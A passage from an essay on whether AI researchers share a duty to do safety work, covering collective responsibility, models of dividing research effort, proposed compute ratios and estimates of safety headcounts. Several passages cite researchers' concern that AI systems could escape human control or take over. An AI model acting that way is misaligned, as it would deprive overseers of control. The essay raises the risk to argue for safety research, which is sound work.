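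Defenders of the strong claim sometimes ask what would happen if everybody left safety to somebody else. It would be a disaster, but researchers could avoid it without all doing safety research. Each could follow the rule of making sure that someone suitable does the work, and doing it themselves if they are the best placed and nobody else will. That rule is close to the weak claim.

### Whether a field can be responsible at all

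The weak claim still assumes that a field can have a responsibility that its members share. A company can decide to act and then do so, but AI research as a whole has no membership list and nobody who can decide on its behalf. It may therefore seem no more capable of having duties than the set of all left-handed people.

Virginia Held argues in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970) that a random collection of people can be responsible for failing to act when any reasonable person could see what to do. In one of her examples, strangers in a subway car watch one passenger attack another, although together they could easily stop him. In another, passers-by find a man trapped in a collapsed building but disagree about how to free him. Here the right action is not obvious, so Held does not blame them for failing to take it, but they may still be responsible for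 failing to form a group that could decide.

AI research is more like the collapsed building. Researchers disagree about which risks are serious and which projects would reduce them, so nobody could fairly blame the field for failing to carry out a particular safety programme. But one could blame it for having no way to find out whether enough people were working on safety, or to respond if they weren't.

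In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties*, Stephanie Collins (2013) argues that a group with no means of making decisions cannot have duties of its own, but that each of its members may have a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act. This helps explain Rogaway's remark about failure falling on no one and on everyone. Each researcher can have a duty to help the field become able to repair itself, even though no single researcher has to repair it.

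The first step in organising a group often needs no coordination, which weakens the objection that researchers who cannot coordinate to do safety work may be equally unable to set up an organisation. One passer-by can say "let's decide who lifts what", and one researcher can propose that a conference count its safety papers. Her duty is to make a reasonable attempt, and she can fulfil it even if her colleagues vote the proposal down.

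AI researchers already have companies, university departments and conferences through which they can make collective decisions. Cryptographers have used the International Association for Cryptologic Research in this way. Rogaway notes that its bylaws list serving the public welfare among its purposes. In May 2014 its members adopted a resolution that repudiated mass surveillance and called for faster work on techniques to protect privacy. The resolution did not itself protect anyone's messages, but members could then ask what the association had done to protect privacy.

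### When other people do less than their share

Suppose a field of 1,000 researchers needs 10,000 hours of safety checks on new papers each year. If everybody helps, each researcher has to give ten hours. If only 400 give their ten hours, 6,000 hours are missing. The 400 could make up the difference by giving 25 hours each, but they may reasonably ask why they should do other people's work as well as their own.

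Liam Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that people who do their share do not have to make up for those who don't. He sees doing good as a shared project in which nobody has to sacrifice more than she would if everyone else complied. Each of the 400 who comply therefore owes only ten hours, and the 600 who don't are to blame for the work left undone.

Peter Singer replies to this kind of view in *The Life You Can Save* (2009) with a case in which ten children are drowning in a pond and ten adults could each save one. Five of the adults walk away. Singer thinks it would be terrible for the other five to save one child each and then leave, when they could easily save the rest. Anja Karnein adds in *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014) that the unfairness is between those who helped and those who did not, and that the people who need help should not suffer for it.

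These replies are persuasive when helping more takes little effort and someone will plainly suffer without it. A researcher who can spot a dangerous flaw in an hour shouldn't refuse just because she has already done her ten hours. The replies are less persuasive as the burden grows. If only 50 of the 1,000 took part, each would have to work 200 hours, or five weeks, to close the gap. By then, they might do more good by persuading the conference to require checks than by doing more themselves. Murphy's limit therefore matters more for the strong claim, which could require someone to give up a career, than for the weak one.

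### If someone else would do the work anyway

Researchers also defend risky work by saying that someone else would do it if they refused. Rogaway offers some evidence for this claim. He writes that American companies never had difficulty recruiting the hundreds of thousands of scientists and engineers who built weapons systems during the Cold War and later wars.

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist who needs work and could get a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he turns it down, another chemist will take it and pursue the research with greater zeal. A person who looks only at consequences seems bound to tell George to accept. Williams thought this reasoning wrongly ignored that George would be acting against commitments central to his life.

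Even a person who cares only about consequences should doubt that replacement is complete. When one researcher leaves a profession, employers have to pay slightly more to attract others. Some people join because of the higher pay, and some employers hire fewer people. If a 1% rise in pay increases the supply of researchers by s% and reduces the demand for them by d%, one departure lowers the number employed by about

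d / (s + d)

of a person. If s and d are equal, the profession shrinks by half a person. If supply is only a third as responsive as demand, perhaps because training takes years, it shrinks by three quarters of one. The formula treats researchers as interchangeable, so a refusal by someone with rare skills would probably matter more.

Replacement can also weaken the case for moving into safety, which is another problem for the strong claim. If many good candidates apply for a safety post, the efficiency researcher who takes it adds only the difference between her work and what the next candidate would have done there, plus whatever that candidate does instead. But nobody can replace her as the person who knows that her own method did badly on a refusal test.

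Some philosophers think that being replaceable is a poor excuse, even if someone else would have done exactly the same work. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act which makes no difference by itself may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Otherwise, each of ten people who built something terrible together could excuse themselves by saying that the other nine would have built it anyway with a replacement.

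Refusals may also change what other people are willing to do. Luccioni and Bengio give the example of the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, which 133 countries signed. The United States did not sign, but American companies still stopped making the mines, which Luccioni and Bengio attribute to stigma and falling demand. They use this example to answer the argument that a treaty against autonomous weapons would be useless because some countries would not sign. It is only one example, and other things may have influenced the companies, but it shows that a refusal can be worthwhile even if not everyone joins.

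### What researchers can do without changing topic

Checking one's own work is the easiest duty to justify. Luccioni and Bengio discuss COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists reported racial bias in its scores only after courts had begun using it. Its maker disputed the finding, but Luccioni and Bengio are surely right that the developers should have looked for bias before anyone's sentence could depend on the scores.

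Researchers who review other people's papers can catch risks the authors missed, and they cannot assume that an ethics board has already done so. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) explains that university boards are often equipped to judge only how a study treats its research subjects, and that European institutions often don't formally review the ethics of research ideas. A paper on making AI training cheaper has no research subjects, so the first outsider to ask about its risks may be a conference reviewer.

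Hiring has longer-lasting effects, because the people a department appoints will choose their own successors. Rogaway asks candidates for faculty jobs what they think the ethical responsibilities of computer scientists are. One candidate, who worked on data mining, told him that she felt none and was "a body without a soul". If more departments asked, most candidates would presumably learn to give a better answer, so a researcher on a hiring committee could have a more lasting effect by arguing for a post in safety.

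Teachers can prepare people for such questions before they apply for jobs. Luccioni and Bengio note that very few machine-learning researchers have had any training in them. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes a lecture that uses cryptography to introduce dual use, where the same tool can do good or harm with little or no change. The lecture asks students who the "good guys" are and how that might change with the situation. *Teaching Resources for Embedding Ethics in Mathematics* (2023) has students explain some of the surveillance methods that Snowden revealed, discuss what sort of technically trained people may have built them, and then summarise Rogaway's essay. Students may forget this when they need a job. In nearly 20 years of advising undergraduates, Rogaway found that the wish to do socially worthwhile work almost never influenced their choice of employer.

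People who help distribute money can support neglected work or protect it. Rogaway writes that in 1996 the NSA tried to stop the National Science Foundation from giving him a grant, but the official in charge refused and told him about the request. Recipients can also refuse money, though this is easier when they have another source. *Reflecting on the moral character of cryptographic work* credits cryptocurrency, despite its scams, with giving cryptographers an alternative to military funding.

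Speaking publicly is the duty that Rogaway's third ground supports best. He helped to organise an open letter against mass surveillance that more than 50 American researchers signed, and Luccioni and Bengio commend a similar letter on autonomous weapons. They call speaking up an opportunity, "if not the duty". Their hesitation to call it a duty seems right, since an employee may lose her job for speaking up, though a tenured professor probably won't.

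Refusing a project can require a greater sacrifice than any of these. Luccioni and Bengio hope that researchers will see autonomous weapons and automatic surveillance as clear violations of fundamental rights, but they consider more efficient advertising debatable. Rogaway once joined an unsuccessful application for military funding and says he would not do so again. Under either position, the efficiency researcher could keep working on efficiency and still decline to adapt her method for a particular customer.

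### Whether a duty held by all is performed by none

Critics of collective responsibility often say that when a job belongs to everybody, nobody does it. They are right if the weak claim is only a general instruction to care about safety. Such an instruction gives the efficiency researcher no specific task, and she can easily assume that a colleague is already doing the work.

In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), an essay about duties to foreigners, Robert Goodin suggested that many special duties are a way of carrying out general duties that everyone has. For example, all the doctors in a hospital want all the patients to get good care, but patients would do badly if every doctor gave each of them a few minutes. It is better to assign each patient to a particular doctor. The same reasoning can justify having a safety team, and it can also justify giving smaller safety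 tasks to people outside the team.

| Task | Who has to do it | How others could tell that it was not done |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a new method | The researcher who developed it | She hands it over without test results |
| Reviewing a paper for risks | The reviewers whom the conference chose | They leave that part of the form empty |
| Hiring for safety | The head of the department or team | The post does not exist or stays vacant |
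| Teaching | The lecturer on a required course | The syllabus does not cover it |
| Funding | The members of the grant panel | The published awards include no safety projects |
| Speaking publicly | Anyone with relevant knowledge | Usually they could not |
| Refusing a project | Whoever receives the offer | Usually they could not |

The critics' charge is weak against the first five tasks, because each has an owner and leaves a record, but it is stronger against the last two. A field can't assign someone to raise the alarm about a danger that no one has noticed yet, and outsiders rarely learn who turned down a project or who should have. For these tasks, the field has to rely largely on people's consciences and on protecting those who act on them.

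Assigning a task does not end everyone else's responsibility. If a hospital assigns a patient to a doctor who never comes, the other doctors cannot leave him untreated just because he is not on their list. The efficiency researcher is in a similar position. She can leave most safety research to her company's safety team as long as she has reason to think the team can do it. If she learns that the team has lost half its staff or cannot get access to the models, she has to act, even if all she can do is tell someone who can fix the problem.

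## The view that specialisation is acceptable until too few do the work

The middle position holds that specialisation is acceptable only while enough people work on safety, so it depends on having some idea of how many are needed. Without that, the efficiency researcher can't tell whether to worry if a safety team of ten loses five people. Someone who holds this view can accept what Kitcher and Strevens wrote about the gains from dividing up research and still think that AI researchers have divided it badly.

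When the number of safety researchers falls below the threshold, not everyone is obliged to change jobs. In the earlier example, where the field had 20 safety researchers and needed 100, the 900 people who stayed in their jobs could help by paying for the new posts or by not competing with the safety team for staff.

Governments could use a threshold as well. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say that if governments ever need to intervene as AI systems take over more AI research, they should first specify the point at which this automation is likely to bring severe risks. Past that point, governments would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads existing AI faster. Fist and colleagues are unsure that such an intervention would do more good than harm, so they favour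 preparations that governments would have little reason to regret if it proves unnecessary.

Their threshold is a level of danger, whereas people who worry that the field neglects safety usually have in mind a level of effort. A level of effort is harder to define because effort can be too low in several ways.

### A fixed ratio to capabilities research

The simplest test of whether too few people work on safety is a minimum ratio of safety research to capabilities research. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, has helped popularise it. The University of Toronto's *Risks of artificial intelligence must be considered as the technology evolves* reports that he told a Toronto conference in 2023 that 99 very smart people were trying to make AI better and one was trying to stop it from taking over. He suggested that governments encourage companies to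 put "comparable resources" into preventing a takeover. Malay Mail's *‘Like a car with no steering wheel’* (2026) reports that in April that year he still put safety's share of AI work at "maybe one percent".

Neither figure is a count. The first covers only work on keeping AI under human control, which is the narrow definition of safety, while the second could cover much more.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues made the best-known proposal for a ratio in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; published in *Science* in May 2024). They call on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are on safety. Companies can make models more capable by training bigger ones with more computing power, but Bengio and colleagues think this will not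 solve most safety problems, which need dedicated research. They also argue that preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early.

These are reasons to spend much more than 3%, but not to choose a third over a quarter or a half. Bengio and colleagues describe a third as comparable to the funding for capabilities. If capabilities got the other two thirds, safety would get only half as much, so they may have expected some of the budget to go to neither. Their third also covers safety in the broad sense, including work on reducing bias.

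Hinton's own figure varies. In June 2024 he wanted companies to spend 20–30% of their computing resources on studying how AI might escape human control, according to BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024). A year later, in CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, he put the share at "like a third". These are plainly rough figures, so it would be wrong to say that a company spending 28% had failed.

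These differences matter less than which total the ratio is measured against. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that uses 50% of its computing power (compute) for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. A third of this company's research compute would be about 18% of its total compute, while a third of the total would be nearly twice as much. Gan also notes that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to put 20% of the compute it had secured by then into aligning superintelligent AI over four years. Because that amount was fixed, it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total compute as the company bought more chips.

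Outsiders usually cannot check such ratios. CBS News asked the companies in its report how much of their compute went to safety research, and none gave a number. Anthropic has since estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). A third would be more than five times that share. However, the estimate covers only one company and one week, and compute is a poor proxy for the number of people working on safety, since a theorist may use almost none while one large experiment may use a great deal.

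In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job they run on their chips and publish the totals. They think basic logs would not withstand determined cheating, but that further auditing could keep the error to about 6%. In their example of a deliberate slowdown, capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, and customers get 51%. A company that did this would improve its ratio of safety to capabilities research even if it did no more safety research, and it could also improve the ratio by moving its RLHF team into the safety department.

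Even if a ratio is accurate, whether it is the right one may depend on the size of the field. In the version of the two-project example where safety needs half as many people as capabilities, the best share for safety falls from 56% in a field of 20 to 38% in a field of 100 and 34% in a field of 1,000.

### A minimum number for a working community

If a third of a nine-person field works on safety, those three people could hardly review one another's papers, repeat one another's experiments and train their successors. Another test is therefore whether enough people work on safety to sustain a research community, however many work on capabilities.

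The two-project example shows how much a minimum can matter. In its original form, the first person to join the safety project added more than anyone after her. Suppose instead that the first ten achieve nothing by themselves, perhaps because they have to build tools and agree on methods before anyone can get results. With n people on the project, where n is more than ten, its chance of success is

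1 − exp(−(n − 10)/20)

The best allocation now puts 55 of the 100 researchers on safety, which gives each project an 89% chance of success. But if all 100 start on capabilities, anyone who moves alone adds nothing to the safety project and takes a little away from the capabilities project. Nobody who expects a reward for her own contribution will move, even if safety earns as much credit as capabilities. Ten people would have to move together and recruit more, or a funder would have to support them until they could produce results.

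Applying this test requires deciding which researchers belong to the same community. A hundred safety researchers spread over 50 topics may be 50 pairs, none able to check its work against anyone else's. The number of people needed also varies by topic, since two people can make progress on a theorem but not on securing a data centre. A community can also pass the test because it is large enough to run workshops and train students, and still be much too small for the problems it has taken on.

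### Coverage of the known problems

Researchers could instead list the problems that need solving and check that somebody competent is working on each. Unlike a total headcount, this would show when hundreds of people are working on a fashionable problem and nobody is working on an equally serious one.

Whether gaps in coverage appear depends on how finely the list divides the subject. Bengio and colleagues name nine areas, including honesty, robustness, and methods for finding out what dangerous things a model can do. A field could cover all nine with nine people. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) divides the technical part of the subject into 105 areas, which makes gaps very likely.

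O'Brien and colleagues surveyed experts to find out which research areas most deserved more funding. They asked the experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They also asked whether another $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. They then ranked the areas by multiplying the two average scores. Research on how new abilities emerge as models grow came first, followed by tests of whether a model could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

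The ranking is based on very few opinions. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers and 53 responded, with each area receiving about five assessments on average. The top area's perfect score for importance came from three people. If one of them had answered 4 instead of 5, the score would have dropped to 4.67, the same as for the weapons tests. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly people who had published in the areas on the list and encouraged them to rate only what they knew well. Many respondents were therefore probably rating the importance of their own work.

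The survey also shows why a problem may not be adequately covered just because one small team is working on it. Eight areas scored high on importance but low on what $10 million could achieve. Some concerned security, such as controlling access to models and protecting the supply of hardware and software. Others required a deep understanding of how models reason. O'Brien and colleagues think these areas probably need larger programmes lasting several years.

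A coverage test also includes only known problems. Bengio and colleagues warn that future systems may fail in ways that researchers have seen only in theory or in laboratory experiments, and there may be other failures that nobody has thought of. O'Brien and colleagues left out governance and social questions to keep their survey technical. That is reasonable for a survey, but researchers who used its list to judge whether the field was doing enough would overlook those questions.

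### Keeping pace with capabilities

The amount of safety research could stay the same while AI systems become much more powerful. This suggests treating safety as adequate if researchers learn to control new capabilities at least as fast as they create them.

Comparing progress in safety with progress in capabilities requires a measure of each. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into a rough measure of capabilities. Safety has no equivalent. Ren and colleagues found that some safety tests largely measure general ability, while scores on others worsen as ability rises. An average of them would therefore not mean much.

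People who propose rules of this kind therefore tend to measure danger and spending instead. In the LessWrong forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) suggests that companies commit 25% of their compute to safety by the time a model scores 205 ECI points, and raise the share as capabilities grow. ptd puts GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, at 169. The 25% figure comes from nuclear power where, at the lower end, safety often makes up 20–30% of the cost of building a plant.

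The other assumptions are that the worst AI-assisted attack so far did $3–6 billion of damage, that the worst nuclear disaster did $700 billion, and that AI becomes twice as dangerous with every five points on the index. The 36 points between 169 and 205 are 7.2 doublings, which would multiply the damage by 147. That gives roughly $440–880 billion, about as much as the nuclear disaster.

ptd admits that the doubling assumption is heavily simplified. The nuclear comparison is also loose, because the cost of a containment building is not research. Still, this proposal has an advantage over a fixed ratio, since it explains why a share that was adequate for one generation of models might be too small for the next.

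Gan's model gives a reason to put resources into safety earlier than ptd suggests. It covers an imagined 18 months in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces every later danger, so what people learn in the first month protects them for the other 17. Under Gan's main assumptions, the ratio of compute for safety to compute for customers should therefore be highest near the beginning. A field that only kept pace would gain much of its knowledge too late to benefit from it.

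In Gan's pessimistic scenario, extra safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% if customers give up 11.5% of their service during the period. In a milder scenario, the chance falls from 25% to 14%. Gan says these numbers follow from judgments about risk and are not estimates of the actual danger. The result about timing also assumes, among other things, that safety knowledge grows with the share of compute spent on it rather than the amount. If safety researchers need powerful models to experiment on, as many of them believe, some of the most useful work will have to wait for those models.

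A field can also keep pace by slowing capabilities. In Gan's model, halving capabilities research slows it by about 30%, which gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives. But people are also exposed to each dangerous level of capability for longer. Slowing down is therefore worth more if most of the danger comes from moving to a stronger system than if it comes from using the same system month after month.

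### Equal marginal value

Hinton has also framed the question without setting a target for how many researchers should work on safety. U of T News' *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI* quotes him comparing how many people work on capabilities with how many work on safety, and asking, "Where could you make the most impact?" By this test, safety has too few people until moving one more researcher there from capabilities would bring no net gain.

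This test best fits the reason for wanting safety research, and the even split in the two-project example passes it. That example assumed that safety and capabilities work earned equal credit. The following extension drops that assumption and is an illustration, not an estimate of the real field.

The two projects and the 100 researchers are as before, and each researcher's reward is proportional to what she adds to her project's chance of success, as under Strevens's Marge scheme. On capabilities, she receives credit for the full social value of her contribution. On safety, she receives credit for only a fraction c of it. With C people on capabilities and S on safety, one more person adds about exp(−C/20)/20 to the first project and exp(−S/20)/20 to the second. Researchers stop moving when the rewards are equal:

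exp(−C/20) = c × exp(−S/20)

Taking logarithms gives the gap between the two groups:

C − S = 20 ln(1/c)

| Credit for safety as a fraction of its value (c) | Researchers on capabilities | Researchers on safety | Chance that capabilities project succeeds | Chance that safety project succeeds | Expected number of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 92% | 92% | 1.84 |
| 1/2 | 57 | 43 | 94% | 88% | 1.83 |
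| 1/10 | 73 | 27 | 97% | 74% | 1.71 |
| 1/100 | 96 | 4 | 99% | 18% | 1.17 |
| Below about 1/148 | 100 | 0 | 99% | 0% | 0.99 |

When c is 1/10, moving one more person to safety would raise that project's chance of success by about 1.3 percentage points and lower the other's by only 0.13. Nobody moves, because a researcher who did would get credit for a tenth of the 1.3 points, which is no more than she gets already. The field fails even though every researcher responds sensibly to the rewards. Lecturing researchers about responsibility may persuade a few, but whoever sets the rewards could change the choices of all 100.

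The table shows no obvious point where specialisation stops being acceptable. Halving the credit for safety does almost no damage, and the losses become serious only when the credit is very low. Low credit does more damage under other reward schemes. If everyone on a project had an equal chance of winning its single prize, as in Kitcher's lottery, nobody would work on safety once the safety prize was worth less than about a fifth of the capabilities prize.

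Nobody can observe most of what this test requires. A manager can't see what one more person would have added, and people who disagree about the danger from AI will value the same safety result very differently. The test can also give the wrong answer. In the version of the example where the first ten people achieve nothing, moving one researcher to an empty safety project brings no gain, so a field with no safety researchers would pass. The test therefore needs to consider larger moves too.

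The people who move could also come from fields outside capabilities research, such as physics or security engineering. Gan makes a similar point that a company can take compute from its customers instead of from capabilities research. In the model, taking it from customers is better if they can immediately use the chips freed when capabilities research finishes. If they can't, slowing capabilities research does them little harm and becomes the better choice.

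### How much spending the risk would justify

The Stanford economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies marginal reasoning to a whole economy. Society should keep spending on reducing the risk until the last dollar brings as much benefit as a dollar of ordinary consumption. If s is the fraction of income that it spends, this condition becomes

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

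Here η is the percentage by which the risk of extinction falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk itself, and V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or around 180 times annual consumption per person. Jones takes 1% as a reasonable benchmark for the risk and 0.01 as a cautious value for η. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, so society should spend about 1.8% of its income.

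In the full model, spending becomes less effective as it grows, and part of the risk remains however much people spend. The baseline assumes a single 1% risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. Jones gives no weight to future generations and assumes that people will build advanced AI in any case. On these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. The following table shows how this level changes when he alters one assumption at a time.

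| Assumption | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| At most a fifth of the risk can be eliminated | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| A future generation as large as the present one also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with assumptions drawn at random from ranges he considered plausible, including a risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in a third.

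The zeros matter, because they show what a sceptic has to believe. In rough terms, society should spend nothing if

effectiveness × years × willingness to pay < 1

where effectiveness is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and willingness to pay is what removing that risk would be worth, measured in years of GDP. At the baseline this comes to 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. Someone who thinks that the risk is 0.1% instead of 1% gets 0.3 and should spend nothing. So should someone who accepts the 1% but thinks that spending is five times less effective, since that gives 0.6.

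Two people can therefore accept the whole argument and still disagree about whether the field does too little. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, could accept Jones's formula and put in smaller numbers. The calculation also covers only extinction, so it doesn't show how many people should work on biased hiring tools, which also matters under the broad definition of safety.

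In an article for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026), Jones said he couldn't give the exact right amount to spend, but that it was "way bigger than anything we’re spending now". One per cent of American GDP, more than $310 billion a year, would employ 310,000 researchers at a million dollars each, far more than anyone could train quickly. The money would also have to pay for many other things, such as defences against engineered viruses, so Jones's estimate is evidence that society spends too little but a poor guide to how many AI researchers should change jobs.

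Using a different calculation, Growiec and Prettner (2025) also arrive at a large figure in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that even if the risk is estimated at only around 1%, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid it. But this is the value of guaranteed safety, and spending on research can't guarantee a good outcome.

Companies might spend too little on safety even if their managers accept estimates like these. Jones describes competition between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company thinks that slowing down alone would change nothing and that it is safer to be in front. A company pays for all of its own safety research while people everywhere share the benefit, much like a researcher who gets credit for a small fraction of what she contributes. Jones suggests that a tax on GPUs, the chips used for AI, could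 fund safety research. This would increase the rewards for safety work without requiring any one company to fall behind.

### Whether more people would help

Some people who take the danger seriously doubt that more technical research is the first priority. In February 2026, 59 people prominent in work on existential risk answered a survey about where the field's resources should go. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity would die out or permanently lose control of its future before 2100 was 25%. Yet they leaned very slightly towards spending less on the risk of misaligned AI taking over, with an average of −0.14 on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Those who expected AI to be able to do most jobs by 2032 tended to want more spending on this risk, while those who expected this later tended to want less.

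Respondents could also choose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14 options, well behind advocacy and policy. This suggests that concern about AI does not always lead people to want more safety researchers. But the respondents came largely from one circle of like-minded people, and some critics thought the question unclear because respondents could assume either that total resources would grow or that they were fixed.

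In essays written for the same meeting, participants mostly agreed that the field was short of talented people, not money. One respondent cared more about attracting experienced people who could found and lead organisations than about recruiting juniors. Suppose the 20 specialists in the earlier example can each supervise two newcomers. If all 80 missing researchers arrive at once, half will have no supervisor, and the specialists will have less time for their own research.

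New researchers also need problems on which they can make progress. Bengio and colleagues concede that some safety problems may require leaps, and that nobody knows whether technical work can solve them in time. Some evidence suggests that good problems are not the main shortage, since 52 of the 53 experts whom O'Brien and colleagues surveyed rated at least one area highly both for importance and for what $10 million could achieve. But those experts had an interest in seeing their areas funded, and they were judging what money could achieve, so their ratings do not show that a newcomer could contribute without help.

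A shortage of mentors affects how fast the field can add safety researchers more than how many it should eventually have. If 20 specialists can train only 40 people this year, the field is still 80 short. The first recruits should then be people who can soon supervise others. The efficiency researcher already knows how to run large experiments and manage a project, so she has less reason than a new graduate to think she would only get in the way.

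## How many researchers work on safety

Nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers, so judging whether there are too few requires an estimate. Some people count staff at safety organisations or AI companies, and others count papers. Their estimates of safety's share of the total range from under 1% to over 8%, largely because they disagree about what counts as safety and what to compare it with.

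### Counting people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) across the field worked on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the same amount split among several part-time people. The estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

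McAleese searched the web for safety organisations, with help from an AI research tool, and found about 70 technical ones and nearly 50 non-technical ones. He checked each one's staff page, LinkedIn and publications, then made "an intuitive guess" at its number of full-time equivalent staff (FTEs). The largest technical group on his list is the British government's AI Security Institute, with 50 FTEs. He gives Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. When a reader was surprised that the companies' numbers were so small, he replied that he had included only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, and that he might be underestimating such fast-growing companies.

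A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley objected that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations. Many others do safety research in universities without belonging to such an organisation or using the label. The count also put CHAI at 10 instead of about 18 and left out several Chinese groups. Other errors made the count too high. McAleese listed 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a member of staff there thought that perhaps a quarter of the work concerned risks from very advanced AI.

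Another reader noticed that McAleese had raised his estimates for past years. In 2022 he estimated that fewer than 50 people had been doing technical safety research in 2016, but by 2025 his estimate for that year was more than 100. If he tends to find people only after they have been in the field for years, he is probably missing many of today's researchers, and the reader suggested that the true current figure could be 50–100% higher. That would mean 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. But part of the revision comes from a change of method. In McAleese's 2022 model, each organisation grows steadily from one person, while in his 2025 model it has its present size in every year since its founding. Google DeepMind therefore appears with 30 safety FTEs in 2010.

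This shortcut also makes growth look slower than it was, because it makes the figures for the early years too high. McAleese's fitted curve for technical FTEs rises by 21% a year, which a reader contrasted with growth of perhaps 30–40% in capabilities research. Given the inflated early figures, this comparison is weak evidence that safety research is falling behind.

Estimates differ most for the AI companies. The companies declined to give the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson their staff numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to estimate them. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) reports that Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is about 3.4% of the companies' combined staff of more than 11,000. Anthropic had 119 of the 373, three times as many as McAleese lists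 for the company.

Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Its broad definition of safety covered security and preventing chatbots from harming users' mental health, and it also counted fellows on temporary contracts and people who report bugs for rewards. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic nevertheless called the figures too low, and Anthropic said all its key teams worked on safety. None of the three gave its own figure, so it is hard to know how far to adjust the estimate.

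The 11,000 employees presumably include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. If only half did research or engineering, the 373 would be nearly 7% of that half.

### Counting papers

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counts safety papers rather than researchers. It trained a machine-learning model to pick out safety articles from a large research database. Semafor, which reported the first results, said that safety made up 2% of AI research overall, 5% of research by American authors and 1% of research by Chinese authors. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* repeated the count for 2018–2023 and again found about 2%, or some 45,000 articles.

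In 2026, ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* extended the data to 2024. The Almanac now lists 11,829 safety articles from 2019–2024 with at least one American author, 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. The same calculation with ETO's figures for all AI research gives about 1.84 million articles, so safety's share is now roughly 3%. The share is 4.5% for articles with American authors and 1.5% for those with Chinese authors.

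Some of the rise from 2% to 3% may come from rounding or from ETO's improvements to its database. The growth figures are better evidence. Between 2019 and 2024, safety articles with American authors increased by 66%, compared with 35% for all AI articles with American authors. For Chinese authors, the increases were 365% and 119%.

ETO describes its definition of safety as very broad and warns that its model sometimes includes articles it shouldn't. Semafor points out that ETO's parent centre has received more than $100 million from Open Philanthropy, which has an interest in showing that safety is neglected. But a broad definition makes safety's share larger, so ETO is unlikely to have chosen its method to get a low number.

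A count of papers at three leading machine-learning conferences gives a higher share. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. It counted papers on fairness, truthfulness and general reliability separately from safety. Safety papers rose from nine (0.3%) in 2019 to 999 (8.3%) in 2026, and the 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

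This definition is narrower than ETO's, but it gives a larger share because the conferences publish only a small, selective part of AI research. About a tenth of the articles that ETO counts as AI are about medical uses, and a hospital study that uses AI to read scans is unlikely to appear at ICML. Some authors may also mention safety in their abstracts because the label has become attractive, which could partly explain the conference figure.

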